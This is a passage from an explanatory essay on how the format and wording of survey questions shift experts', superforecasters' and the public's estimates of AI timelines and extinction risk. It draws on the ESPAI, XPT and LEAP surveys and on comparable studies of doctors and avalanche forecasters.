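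The London survey and the ESPAI also conflict less than their headlines suggest. The ESPAI asked some respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. AI researchers can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. Many can also consider a disaster plausible. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The same group of people could produce the 3.4%, the 5% and the 36%.

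### The size of the effect

Across the ESPAI's four questions, the highest median is twice the lowest, a difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The 2023 means differ by a similar factor of 2.2, from 9% on the long-run question to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. Without the long-run question, which made people divide 100% among five categories, the means range from 14.4% to 19.4%, a factor of only 1.3.

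A factor of two is enough to change a headline or a cost-benefit calculation, but it is much smaller than the factor of 750,000 in the public survey. This difference doesn't show that AI researchers are less sensitive to format than the public, because AI Impacts changed only the wording. The researchers' answers might have fallen just as far if they had filled in "1 in X" after reading about lightning.

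## What changes when people are asked for a year instead of a probability?

AI Impacts varied only the wording of its extinction questions, but it also varied the format of its questions about timing. When the ESPAI asks how soon AI will be able to do something, half of the respondents give probabilities for set dates and the other half give dates for set probabilities.

One of the survey's milestones is an AI system that folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. For the fixed-year question, respondents estimate how likely this is to be feasible within the next 10, 20 and 50 years. For the fixed-probability question, they estimate how many years until there is "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)" that it is feasible.

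Both questions ask for points on the same curve, which shows the chance that the event has happened by each date and so never falls. Suppose someone puts the chance of laundry-folding AI at 10% within 4 years, 30% within 10, 50% within 20, 80% within 50 and 90% within 80. They should answer the fixed-year question, which asks for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, with 30%, 50% and 80%. They should answer the fixed-probability question, which asks when the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, with 4, 20 and 80 years. The two sets of answers share only one point, 50% within 20 years, but they describe the same belief.

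### The gap in the AI surveys

Each respondent had an equal chance of getting either format and kept it for the whole survey, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs, but their answers differed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median researcher who got the fixed-probability question expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (AI that outperforms people at all tasks) within 40 years. The median researcher who got the fixed-year question put the chance within 40 years at 30%. The comparison is possible because AI Impacts mistakenly typed 40 years instead of 50 in the fixed-year question.

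Medians allow an exact comparison here. If half of a group thinks the chance reaches 50% within 40 years, then half of it must put the chance at year 40 at 50% or more. The 2016 medians can therefore be compared wherever the two formats cover the same year:

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance implied by fixed-probability answers | Chance given in fixed-year answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
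| AI can replace truck drivers | 10 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| AI can replace truck drivers | 20 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| AI can replace retail salespeople | 20 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| AI can do all tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| AI can replace surgeons | 50 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| AI can replace people in all occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| AI can replace AI researchers | 50 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |

The fixed-year answers are lower in every row except the first, where they match. The largest differences, up to 0.7 orders of magnitude, are for milestones that researchers thought were a long way off.

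Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found an effect of format in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. After adjusting for respondents' gender, seniority, citations and region, they estimated that people who got the fixed-probability format expected high-level machine intelligence in about 29% fewer years, though the result was only just statistically significant. The difference between regions was much larger, with researchers who had studied in North America expecting high-level machine intelligence to take nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

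The gap persisted in the later surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2022 figures for each format, and Grace and colleagues give those for 2023. Each figure is the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey | Fixed-probability format | Fixed-year format | Both combined | Ratio between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37 years | 1.6 |
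| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 24 years | 2.0 |

The formats were 17 years apart in both surveys, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved from one survey to the next. But the forecast came 12 years closer in each format, so anyone tracking how opinion had changed would have reached the same conclusion from either. Someone who instead compared the fixed-probability result from 2022 (29 years) with the fixed-year result from 2023 (34 years) would conclude that researchers expected slower progress than before, when in fact they expected much faster progress.

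AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that non-specialists recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also forecast later dates in the fixed-year format. AI Impacts calls the evidence for the bias modest and says it doesn't know which format is more reliable.

### Why asking for a probability might give later dates

People who doubt that something will ever happen can easily express this in the fixed-year format by lowering all three percentages. The fixed-probability format makes this harder, because asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will never replace surgeons has no date to give for 90%. They can write "never", but if they write "100 years" instead, they will seem more confident that AI will replace surgeons than they are. This would explain why the gap was small for the job of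 truck driver, which most researchers expected AI to be able to do, and large for the job of AI researcher.

The labels "a small chance" and "a high chance" may also affect the answers. They appear only in the fixed-probability question, and respondents may have responded to the words instead of the numbers. If "a small chance" suggests about 3% to them, they will give an earlier date than they would for 10%.

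For unlikely events, the tendency for estimates to drift towards 50% should have the opposite effect, raising low percentages and making the event seem to arrive sooner in the fixed-year format. So it can't explain the gap on the question about all occupations, where the fixed-year answer was 3%.

AI Impacts could test the first explanation by asking some respondents for the dates at which the chance reaches 5%, 10% and 20%, without mentioning 50% or 90%. If the higher probabilities make people assume that the event will happen, these respondents should give a later date for 10% than the others do.

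### How the survey combines the two formats

The ESPAI's headline dates combine answers from both formats. The team first fits a curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. It then averages everyone's curves, so the combined probability for 2040, say, is the mean of all the individual probabilities for 2040. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

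Dates have no upper limit, so a few very distant answers can distort their average. Averaging the curves avoids this problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, used both formats and asked people to guess what others would forecast. When members of the public guessed the year that the public would give, the median was 2050 but the mean was 2118, because some people named very distant years. When they guessed a percentage instead, the median was 40% and the mean was 44%. In the 2023 ESPAI, some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. One such answer would make an average of dates useless, but it hardly affects an average of probabilities.

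Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method can misrepresent researchers who think the event will probably never happen. A researcher who answers 1%, 2% and 3% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years may mean this, but the fitted curve still reaches 50% at some distant date. The fixed-year format depends more on such extrapolation, because many of its answers are well below 50%. The curve-fitting may therefore have widened the gap in 2022 and 2023, but it can't have created all of it, since the 2016 medians differ without any fitting.

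In 2017, Grace and colleagues explained that they gave the formats equal weight because earlier research didn't clearly show which was more accurate. That is reasonable, but if one format is right, averaging makes the forecast less accurate, and if both give dates that are too early or too late, the average will be wrong in the same direction.

### All tasks or all occupations

A difference in wording had a larger effect on the ESPAI's dates than the difference in format. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but in every survey it was much later:

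| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The occupations date is 93 years after 2023, nearly four times as far away as the tasks date, which is 24 years after. Answers to the two question formats differ by a factor of two.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this, but the questions differ in several ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads only the words "every task". The tasks question also told people to assume that science would continue without major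 disruption, and the occupations question didn't. That should make the tasks date somewhat earlier, but fear of disruption seems unlikely to account for 69 years.

The two wordings' probabilities differed even more for the near future. In 2016, the median fixed-year answer for the next 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations, a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of two between the ESPAI's extinction questions. But the 0.01% comes from a small group, since fewer than 100 people answered the occupations question in both formats together. If many of them typed 0% and many others typed 1% or more, the median could have been a number that hardly anyone chose. A few more answers of 1% might have reduced the difference to a factor of ten.

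The result shows that AI researchers will enter tiny percentages when a question makes an event seem remote enough, even if they aren't shown a list of rare events.

### The quantile study

Forecasters face the same choice of format for other quantities that, like dates, can take any value along a range. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a study with the Forecasting Research Institute that they presented at a conference in 2024. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of which involved forecasting.

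One question asked for the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble on May 31, 2024. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the quantile format, they gave five exchange rates that they thought the real rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. The quantile format is a fixed-probability question about something other than time. Everyone answered the same two sets of six questions in the first and last forecasting surveys, with the formats swapped in the last one.

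The study measured reliability, meaning whether the same people did well each time. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in quantile scores in the first and last surveys, but 17% of the variation in probability scores. The quantile format also had higher internal consistency, a measure of whether people who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across the sets of questions, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for the probability format.

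Zhu and colleagues conclude that the quantile format is more reliable and recommend it especially for finding talented forecasters, but they don't show that its forecasts are closer to the truth. They scored each format with a different rule, so the accuracy scores can't be compared directly, and some of the quantile format's advantage comes from the scoring. In their simulations, when the outcome was close to what people expected, scores in the probability format were bunched together, which made it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the right range by luck could get a perfect score.

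The quantile format was also harder to understand. Some people gave five numbers in descending order, or numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. Neither order is possible, because a value with a 75% chance of not being exceeded can't be lower than one with a 50% chance. The abstract of the full preprint reports that such errors were more common in the quantile format.

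These results may not carry over to extinction. An exchange rate always has some value on May 31, but extinction may never happen, so there may be no date to estimate. Also, the lowest probability in the quantile questions was 5%, which is higher than many people's estimate of the chance of extinction over the whole century.

### Turning a date into a probability

Comparing a date with a probability requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest is that the yearly hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already, stays constant. The chance that it happens within t years is then:

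P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the hazard and e^(−λt) is the chance of getting through all t years safely.

Suppose someone in 2026 says that the chance of a catastrophe reaches 10% by 2040. That is 14 years away, so assuming a constant annual rate, λ = −ln(0.9)/14, or about 0.75% a year. At that rate, the chance by 2100, 74 years away, is 1 − e^(−0.0075 × 74), or about 43%. Asked directly for the chance by 2100, the same person might say 5%. The first answer implies a chance more than eight times as high, a difference of about 0.9 orders of magnitude.

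Part of that gap depends on the assumption of a constant hazard. Different assumptions about the danger lead from the same 10% by 2040 to very different figures for 2100:

| Assumption | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| The hazard doubles after 2040 | 63% |
| The hazard is constant | 43% |
| There is an 80% chance that the hazard is zero, and otherwise it is constant | 19% |
| All the danger comes before 2040 | 10% |

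The third row is for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger exists. If it does, it must have a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe by 2040 and is almost certain to cause it by 2100. If it doesn't, the probability doesn't rise with time, so the total can never exceed 20%.

A constant hazard is a reasonable assumption for asteroid impacts, since there is no reason to expect them to become more frequent this century, but it fits AI poorly. The hazard from AI was close to zero when computers could do little, may be highest when very powerful systems first appear, and could fall again if people learn to control them. Nuclear risk presumably rises in a crisis and falls afterwards.

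However, no assumption can reconcile 10% by 2040 with 5% by 2100, because a catastrophe that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2100. The two answers in the illustration are therefore inconsistent by at least a factor of two, and any larger figure depends on a guess about how the person's probability grows over time.

### Do estimates grow with the time horizon?

The XPT asked for the probability of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, which were then about 8, 28 and 78 years away. All three questions use the fixed-year format, but their answers can still be checked for consistency with each other. If the hazard is constant and the total risk is small, the probability by 2100 should be about ten times the probability by 2030.

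| Group and cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Growth from 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, AI | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | 2,000 times |
| Public, nuclear weapons | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3,800 times |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 74 times |

None of the medians fall for later dates, which is the minimum requirement for consistency. But the public's nuclear estimates grow much too slowly. Taken literally, they mean a 1% chance of extinction by 2030, no risk for the next 20 years, and another 1% in the 50 years after that. The tournament took place a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so people could reasonably have thought the danger was greatest in the near future. It is hard to justify expecting no danger between 2030 and 2050.

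Rounding is a better explanation. At a constant hazard, a 2% risk by 2100 corresponds to 0.2% by 2030 and 0.7% by 2050. People who use whole numbers and don't like to type 0 would enter 1% for 2030, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100, as the public did. If so, their estimate for 2030 is about five times what their estimate for 2100 implies. This kind of rounding would inflate estimates more at shorter horizons.

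The public's estimates for AI grow 2,000-fold, but I wouldn't rely much on the 0.001% figure, which may be another median that hardly anyone chose. A slightly different sample might have had a median of 1%, the same as the median for nuclear weapons.

Superforecasters' estimates for AI also grow much faster than a constant hazard would allow, but for a good reason. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) exists, which were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If they thought that only such an AI could cause extinction, the risk by 2030 should be tiny. Dividing their extinction medians by these figures gives a rough chance of extinction by each date if the technology exists by then. That chance rises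 from 0.01% for 2030 to 0.15% for 2050 and 0.5% for 2100. Some increase makes sense, because by 2100 an AI built in the 2040s would have had decades to cause a disaster.

Superforecasters' nuclear estimates are harder to explain because they imply that the yearly hazard is about ten times as high in the second half of the century as before 2030. The forecasters may have expected larger arsenals or deadlier weapons. But the medians also rise roughly tenfold from each date to the next, and people might produce that pattern by removing a zero after the decimal point each time the horizon gets longer, without working out how much risk the extra years add.

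The choice of year affects which risk seems greater. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

People who answer for several dates in a row can see that later dates need higher numbers. Giving each person only one date would be a stricter test. The 2023 ESPAI came close to this with its extinction questions, where the median answer was 5% with or without a 100-year limit.

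### Asking when extinction will become likely

No published study seems to have asked people for the year by which extinction reaches a given probability. The ESPAI asks for dates only in its questions about what AI can do, and its extinction questions all ask for a probability.

In the nearest equivalent, the XPT's public sample gave a median of 2500 for the year humanity would go extinct. If they meant the date by which extinction had a 50% chance of happening, a constant annual risk would imply a chance of about 11% by 2100, roughly twice the 5% they gave directly. The gap is in the same direction as in the AI surveys, where asking for a date also made the event seem more likely. But the question didn't specify a probability, so we can't know whether people had 50% in mind.

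One obstacle to a proper study is that the probability may never get as high as the question requires. A researcher who puts the total risk from AI at 5%, with no time limit, can't say when it will reach 10%. The question would have to use lower levels, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and let people answer "never". Those levels could act as anchors, since people may infer that the risk is small from a list that starts at 0.01%, or large from one that starts at 10%. Randomly assigning different lists would show how strong this effect is. If people gave the same date for 1% whether it was the highest or lowest level on their list, that would be good evidence that they had a real curve of risk over time in mind.

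## Are experts and skilled forecasters less affected?

The Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the 1-in-X format on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024, and no such study seems to have appeared since. So we don't know whether the XPT's main estimates would fall with that format, as the public's did, and can only judge from arguments and indirect evidence.

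An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. Most of the experts had already formed views about these risks, so the question should influence their answers less. Superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the average graduate, so switching from percentages to odds should confuse them less.

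Another reader agreed, but replied that a drop could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be enormous. Suppose the superforecasters' estimates fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Both groups would be less affected than the public, as the employee predicted. But the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The eightfold gap between the two groups would almost disappear, and both medians would be close to the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. With a world population of eight billion, the expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' median would fall from 30 million to 30,000.

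### How much protection do settled views and skill give?

People with a settled view should give more consistent answers across formats, but the format may have influenced that view when they first formed it. People usually discuss extinction from AI in percentages. Someone who has been saying "10%" for years will probably write "1 in 10" when asked for odds, and so pass a test of consistency. They might still have settled on a much lower number if they had first been asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

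Many experts also lack a settled view on some of the questions they answer. In the XPT, AI specialists got questions about nuclear war, and nuclear specialists got questions about AI. Some AI researchers in the ESPAI said they had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Superforecasters earned the title mostly on short-run questions about elections, prices and protests. Karger says most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. A person can be excellent at telling a 60% chance from a 70% chance without ever having practised telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, though that analysis did not test the effect of question format.

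A comment under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests separately measuring each forecaster's skill with small probabilities. The institute could then leave out forecasters who did badly, or give them less weight, and see how the XPT's results changed. If the medians barely moved, confusion about small numbers would be a less likely explanation for the original medians.

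Question format also affected experts in the studies that compared formats on them. In the 2023 ESPAI, the choice of format changed AI researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence by a factor of two, and changes in wording changed their median estimate of extinction by the same factor. In Slovic and Monahan's experiments on violence, the list of answers with more low options lowered the mean estimate by 0.56 orders of magnitude among laypeople and 0.33 among forensic clinicians, so the clinicians' shift was about 60% as large on a log scale.

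If extinction experts' estimates also moved 60% as far as the public's, they would fall by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, since extinction is a different kind of event and the effect is much larger. But the clinicians' results show that professionals can be less sensitive to format than laypeople and still quite sensitive.

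### Zeros and tiny percentages in the XPT

The XPT's published data show how its participants used the percentage format. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, counted the people who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero:

| Cause of extinction | Answers of zero | Share of all answers | Zeros from superforecasters |
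|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 of 157 | 3.2% | 5 |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 4.3% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 of 161 | 6.2% | 8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 9 of 159 | 5.7% | 6 |

Zero literally means that extinction is impossible, which nobody can know. Grilo supposes that these people meant "astronomically low". The answer box didn't force them to round, since another participant entered a 1 in 100 billion chance of extinction from AI. So at least a few highly skilled forecasters seem to have used zero to mean "basically no", as some members of the public probably did.

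The zeros are little help in predicting how far the group's median estimate would fall in the 1-in-X format. People who typed 0 would have to choose some X, so their recorded answers would rise. But they were already below the median, and any X in the thousands or millions would keep them there, so the median would hardly change. It would fall a lot only if people who had typed something like 1% or 5% gave lower answers.

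The tiny nonzero answers are better evidence for the employee's view. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so as a group they were willing to type very small percentages when they thought an event was that unlikely. The awkwardness of small percentages is therefore a poor explanation for their 0.38% median for 2100.

However, the public sample of graduates also gave a tiny median for 2030, 0.001%, though many of them may have typed 0. Their estimate for 2100 still fell by nearly six orders of magnitude in the new format. The format may therefore also affect superforecasters, even if they are willing to enter very small percentages.

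Experts and superforecasters both gave a median estimate of about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for natural causes such as asteroid impacts. Karger finds this agreement somewhat reassuring, because he had thought experts might be less accurate with low probabilities in general, and so more worried about everything. Both groups could start from data on how often asteroids hit the Earth.

Although the medians matched, individuals disagreed widely, even about natural causes, the risk with the best data. When Grilo's yearly risks are converted into totals for 2100 and the zeros are left out, the middle 90% of answers for natural causes range from about 1 in 7 million to 1%, a spread of 4.8 orders of magnitude.

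### What the spread of answers can tell us

For extinction from AI, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%. This range of 5.6 orders of magnitude is nearly as wide as the gap between the public's two medians. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so a difference in format can't explain why they disagreed. Some may have had firm but opposite beliefs about whether an AI could kill everyone. Others may have shared a similar vague sense that it was unlikely, which one person turned into 1% and another into 0.0001%. Format would probably affect the second group more, because people in the first group based their numbers on an argument and so have a reason to give the same numbers again.

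Researchers could find out which group is larger by asking the same forecasters the same question a few months later, without showing them their first answers. If many of the answers changed by a factor of 100 in either direction, those forecasters never had firm estimates. The XPT collected forecasts at several stages, but its participants argued with each other in between, so a change could mean that someone had persuaded them.

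The spread also determines how many people an experiment on format would need. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range of 5.6 orders of magnitude for the middle 90% implies a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the institute had split the XPT's superforecasters into two groups of 44 and given one group the 1-in-X format, it could have estimated the average shift to within about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. That is easily precise enough to detect a drop of three orders of magnitude, so a shortage of superforecasters doesn't explain why the effect hasn't been tested on them.

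### Family doctors and three scales

Studies of professionals in other fields have compared formats more directly, though none involved probabilities as low as those people give for extinction. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, sent a questionnaire to 300 randomly chosen family doctors in the Netherlands, and 86 completed it. Twelve of the questions each described a common medical situation and asked for one probability. The doctors answered by marking a line labelled with numbers, words such as "improbable", or both. Each doctor used each type of label for four of the questions, and the researchers measured the marks with a ruler.

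The labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the twelve answers. For the question with the lowest estimates, the means were 15% with words, 14% with numbers and 17% with both. The largest gap was 19 percentage points, between 57% with words and 76% with numbers. Only about 29 doctors saw each version of a question, and their answers varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

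The study by Witteman and colleagues does not establish that experts are immune to format. All three lines ran from 0 to 100, so a doctor who chose an answer purely by its position would have made the same mark on each. The researchers would have had to change the range to detect this, as Slovic and Monahan did. The doctors were also judging situations they see every day, with probabilities far from zero.

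The same doctors were very sensitive to how a question listed the possible diagnoses. Three other questions described a patient who had exactly one of several illnesses. Some doctors saw two named illnesses and "other". The rest saw the same two illnesses, three more that the first group's "other" would have covered, and a new "other" for anything left. The probability for the first group's "other" should equal the total for the second group's last four options, but it was much lower:

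| Question | Mean for "other" | Mean total after splitting "other" into four options | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 123% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 33% | 84% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 37% | 112% | 3.0 |

Two of these totals are above 100%, which is impossible. People give a higher total when a question breaks a possibility into named parts. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

Making the answers add up to 100% removes much of the effect. In the first question, the doctors' probabilities for all the options totaled 122% with the short list and 182% with the long one. Scaling both totals down to 100% turns the 66% and 123% into 54% and 68%, a ratio of only 1.3. An earlier study gave doctors the same case and told them to keep the total to 100%, and their estimates rose from 50% with the short list to 69% with the long one. The XPT's experts estimated the risk from each cause in separate questions,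 with no required total, so a longer list of causes might have given a higher total.

### Avalanche forecasters

Scottish avalanche forecasts use words such as "possible" and "likely" for the chance that someone will trigger an avalanche. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked forecast users what these words meant as numbers. They randomly assigned about 335 users to give either a percentage chance, the number of slopes out of 100 that would avalanche, or a rating of their certainty from 0 to 100.

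Users gave lower numbers when they counted slopes. In that format, 54% took "likely" to mean 50 or less, compared with 18% of those who gave a percentage and 16% of those who rated their certainty. The mean for "likely" was 50 when users counted slopes. The overall results imply a mean of about 64 for the other two formats combined, which is 1.3 times as high (0.1 orders of magnitude). The ratio was 1.4 for "possible" and 1.2 for "very likely", so the format mattered most for the least likely event.

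In a separate question, users estimated how likely a person crossing a large, steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each of the five official danger levels. Their estimates were again lower when they gave a number of avalanches per 100 slopes or per 100 days than when they gave a percentage, but the difference was clear only at the two lowest levels. Estimates per 100 slopes and per 100 days did not differ significantly.

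Ebert and colleagues also surveyed 19 of the 24 professional forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service. Because there were so few, the researchers asked all of them to count slopes. Of these forecasters, 53% took "likely" to mean 50 or less, almost exactly the same share as among users who counted slopes. Nobody knows what the forecasters would have said in percentages, so the similar result doesn't show that the format affected both groups equally.

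The professionals may have had a good reason for their low numbers. The official description of a "high" danger level is that triggering an avalanche is likely, and one earlier analysis put the actual chance at that level at no more than about 10% per slope. A forecaster who knows this could sensibly take "likely" to mean much less than 50%, and one of the professionals answered 8 slopes in 100.

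The professionals' answers about the danger levels are more worrying, because they suggest that knowing a danger well doesn't ensure that someone can estimate its probability. At the middle level, called "considerable", their median was 50 avalanches per 100 slopes, while the same analysis suggests at most about 1, so they overestimated the risk by a factor of around 50. The response slider accepted only whole numbers, but that doesn't explain the error, since they could have answered 1.

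### The LEAP scenario question

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). For one question in the first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened.

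The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. By early December, the institute had corrected its report and announcement to present 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

To see the difference, take an expert who thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 10% to choose that scenario even if it doesn't. Her expected share of votes is:

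0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

So she should answer 26%, although she thinks the chance of rapid progress is 20%. This assumes she wants to minimise her expected squared error, which is how the institute scores the question. If she gave the result she considered most likely, she would answer 10%.

Working backwards from the published 23% requires knowing how reliable the experts thought the panel would be, which the survey didn't ask:

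| Expected votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The institute asked about votes because there is no objective test of whether progress was "rapid", whereas it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them best. The critic who worked with the institute on the correction suggested also asking directly for the probability of each scenario, even though nobody could score the answers.

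A vote share and a probability are different quantities, so a gap between them wouldn't be a sign of format sensitivity. But the episode shows that skilled people can misread a question. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that they had done so, and the institute's researchers confused the two quantities in the report. Nobody knows how many other panellists misread the question, so the 23% may mix answers to two different questions.

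During the discussion, one of LEAP's authors said that the panel was also testing whether framing and the way it collects answers affected the results, and that the institute would share more later. No results from those tests seem to have been published by December 2026, although the panel was still running. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, in June. LEAP would be a good place to compare how much question format affects experts, superforecasters and the public, because it already questions all three at the same time.

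### AI forecasting systems

Language models' probabilities also depend on the format. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model set-ups on everyday inferences. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the very ends of the scale less common in all 15, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The test didn't include forecasts or rare events, so it is unclear whether an AI system's estimate of the probability of extinction would be lower in the 1-in-X format.

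## Are AI estimates more format-sensitive than nuclear or pandemic estimates?

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether high estimates of extinction from AI were merely a product of anchoring. The same question applies to any hazard, but the answer matters more if the format affects AI estimates more than others. If the 1-in-X format lowers every estimate by the same factor, AI ranks the same relative to nuclear war and pandemics, and someone dividing a fixed budget among them has little reason to change the split. If it lowers AI estimates more than the rest, AI's high ranking depends on people answering in percentages.

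### What a fair test needs

Researchers would have to ask the same people, or randomly chosen groups, about several hazards in the same two formats. The outcome and the date would also have to match, because a comparison between extinction from AI and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would mix up the hazard with the size of the disaster. They could then compare how far each estimate fell:

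extra sensitivity of AI = log₁₀(AI as a percentage / AI as 1 in X) − log₁₀(nuclear as a percentage / nuclear as 1 in X)

A result of 0 means the format changes the estimates for both hazards by the same factor, and a result of 1 means the AI estimate falls by an extra factor of ten.

The initial estimates for the hazards being compared should also be similar. In the XPT, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear weapons. Suppose both groups then saw a list of rare events and copied the last number on it, 1 in 10 million. The AI estimate would fall by a factor of 300,000 and the nuclear estimate by a factor of 55,000. AI estimates would seem more sensitive by 0.7 orders of magnitude, but only because they started higher.

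The public sample is better suited to the test, because its median for extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear weapons.

### Disagreement between people

People disagree enormously about AI, but this doesn't show that their estimates depend on the format of the question. Format sensitivity is a difference between answers to two versions of a question, whereas people can disagree about a single version. Either can occur without the other. If everyone says 1% in one format and 1 in 10,000 in the other, they agree perfectly, but the format changes their answers by a factor of 100. If half of a group says 50% and the other half says 1 in a million in both formats, they disagree enormously, but the format has no effect.

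Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear risk. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of 4 million, or 6.6 orders of magnitude. The middle 90% of nonzero answers on extinction from AI in the XPT spanned a narrower range, 5.6 orders of magnitude, but the nuclear estimates came from only eight people and a question about a single month.

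Within the XPT, superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear weapons, but there were only 14 of them. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. One explanation the researchers offer is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. That would widen disagreement about AI even if question format had no effect on anyone's answers.

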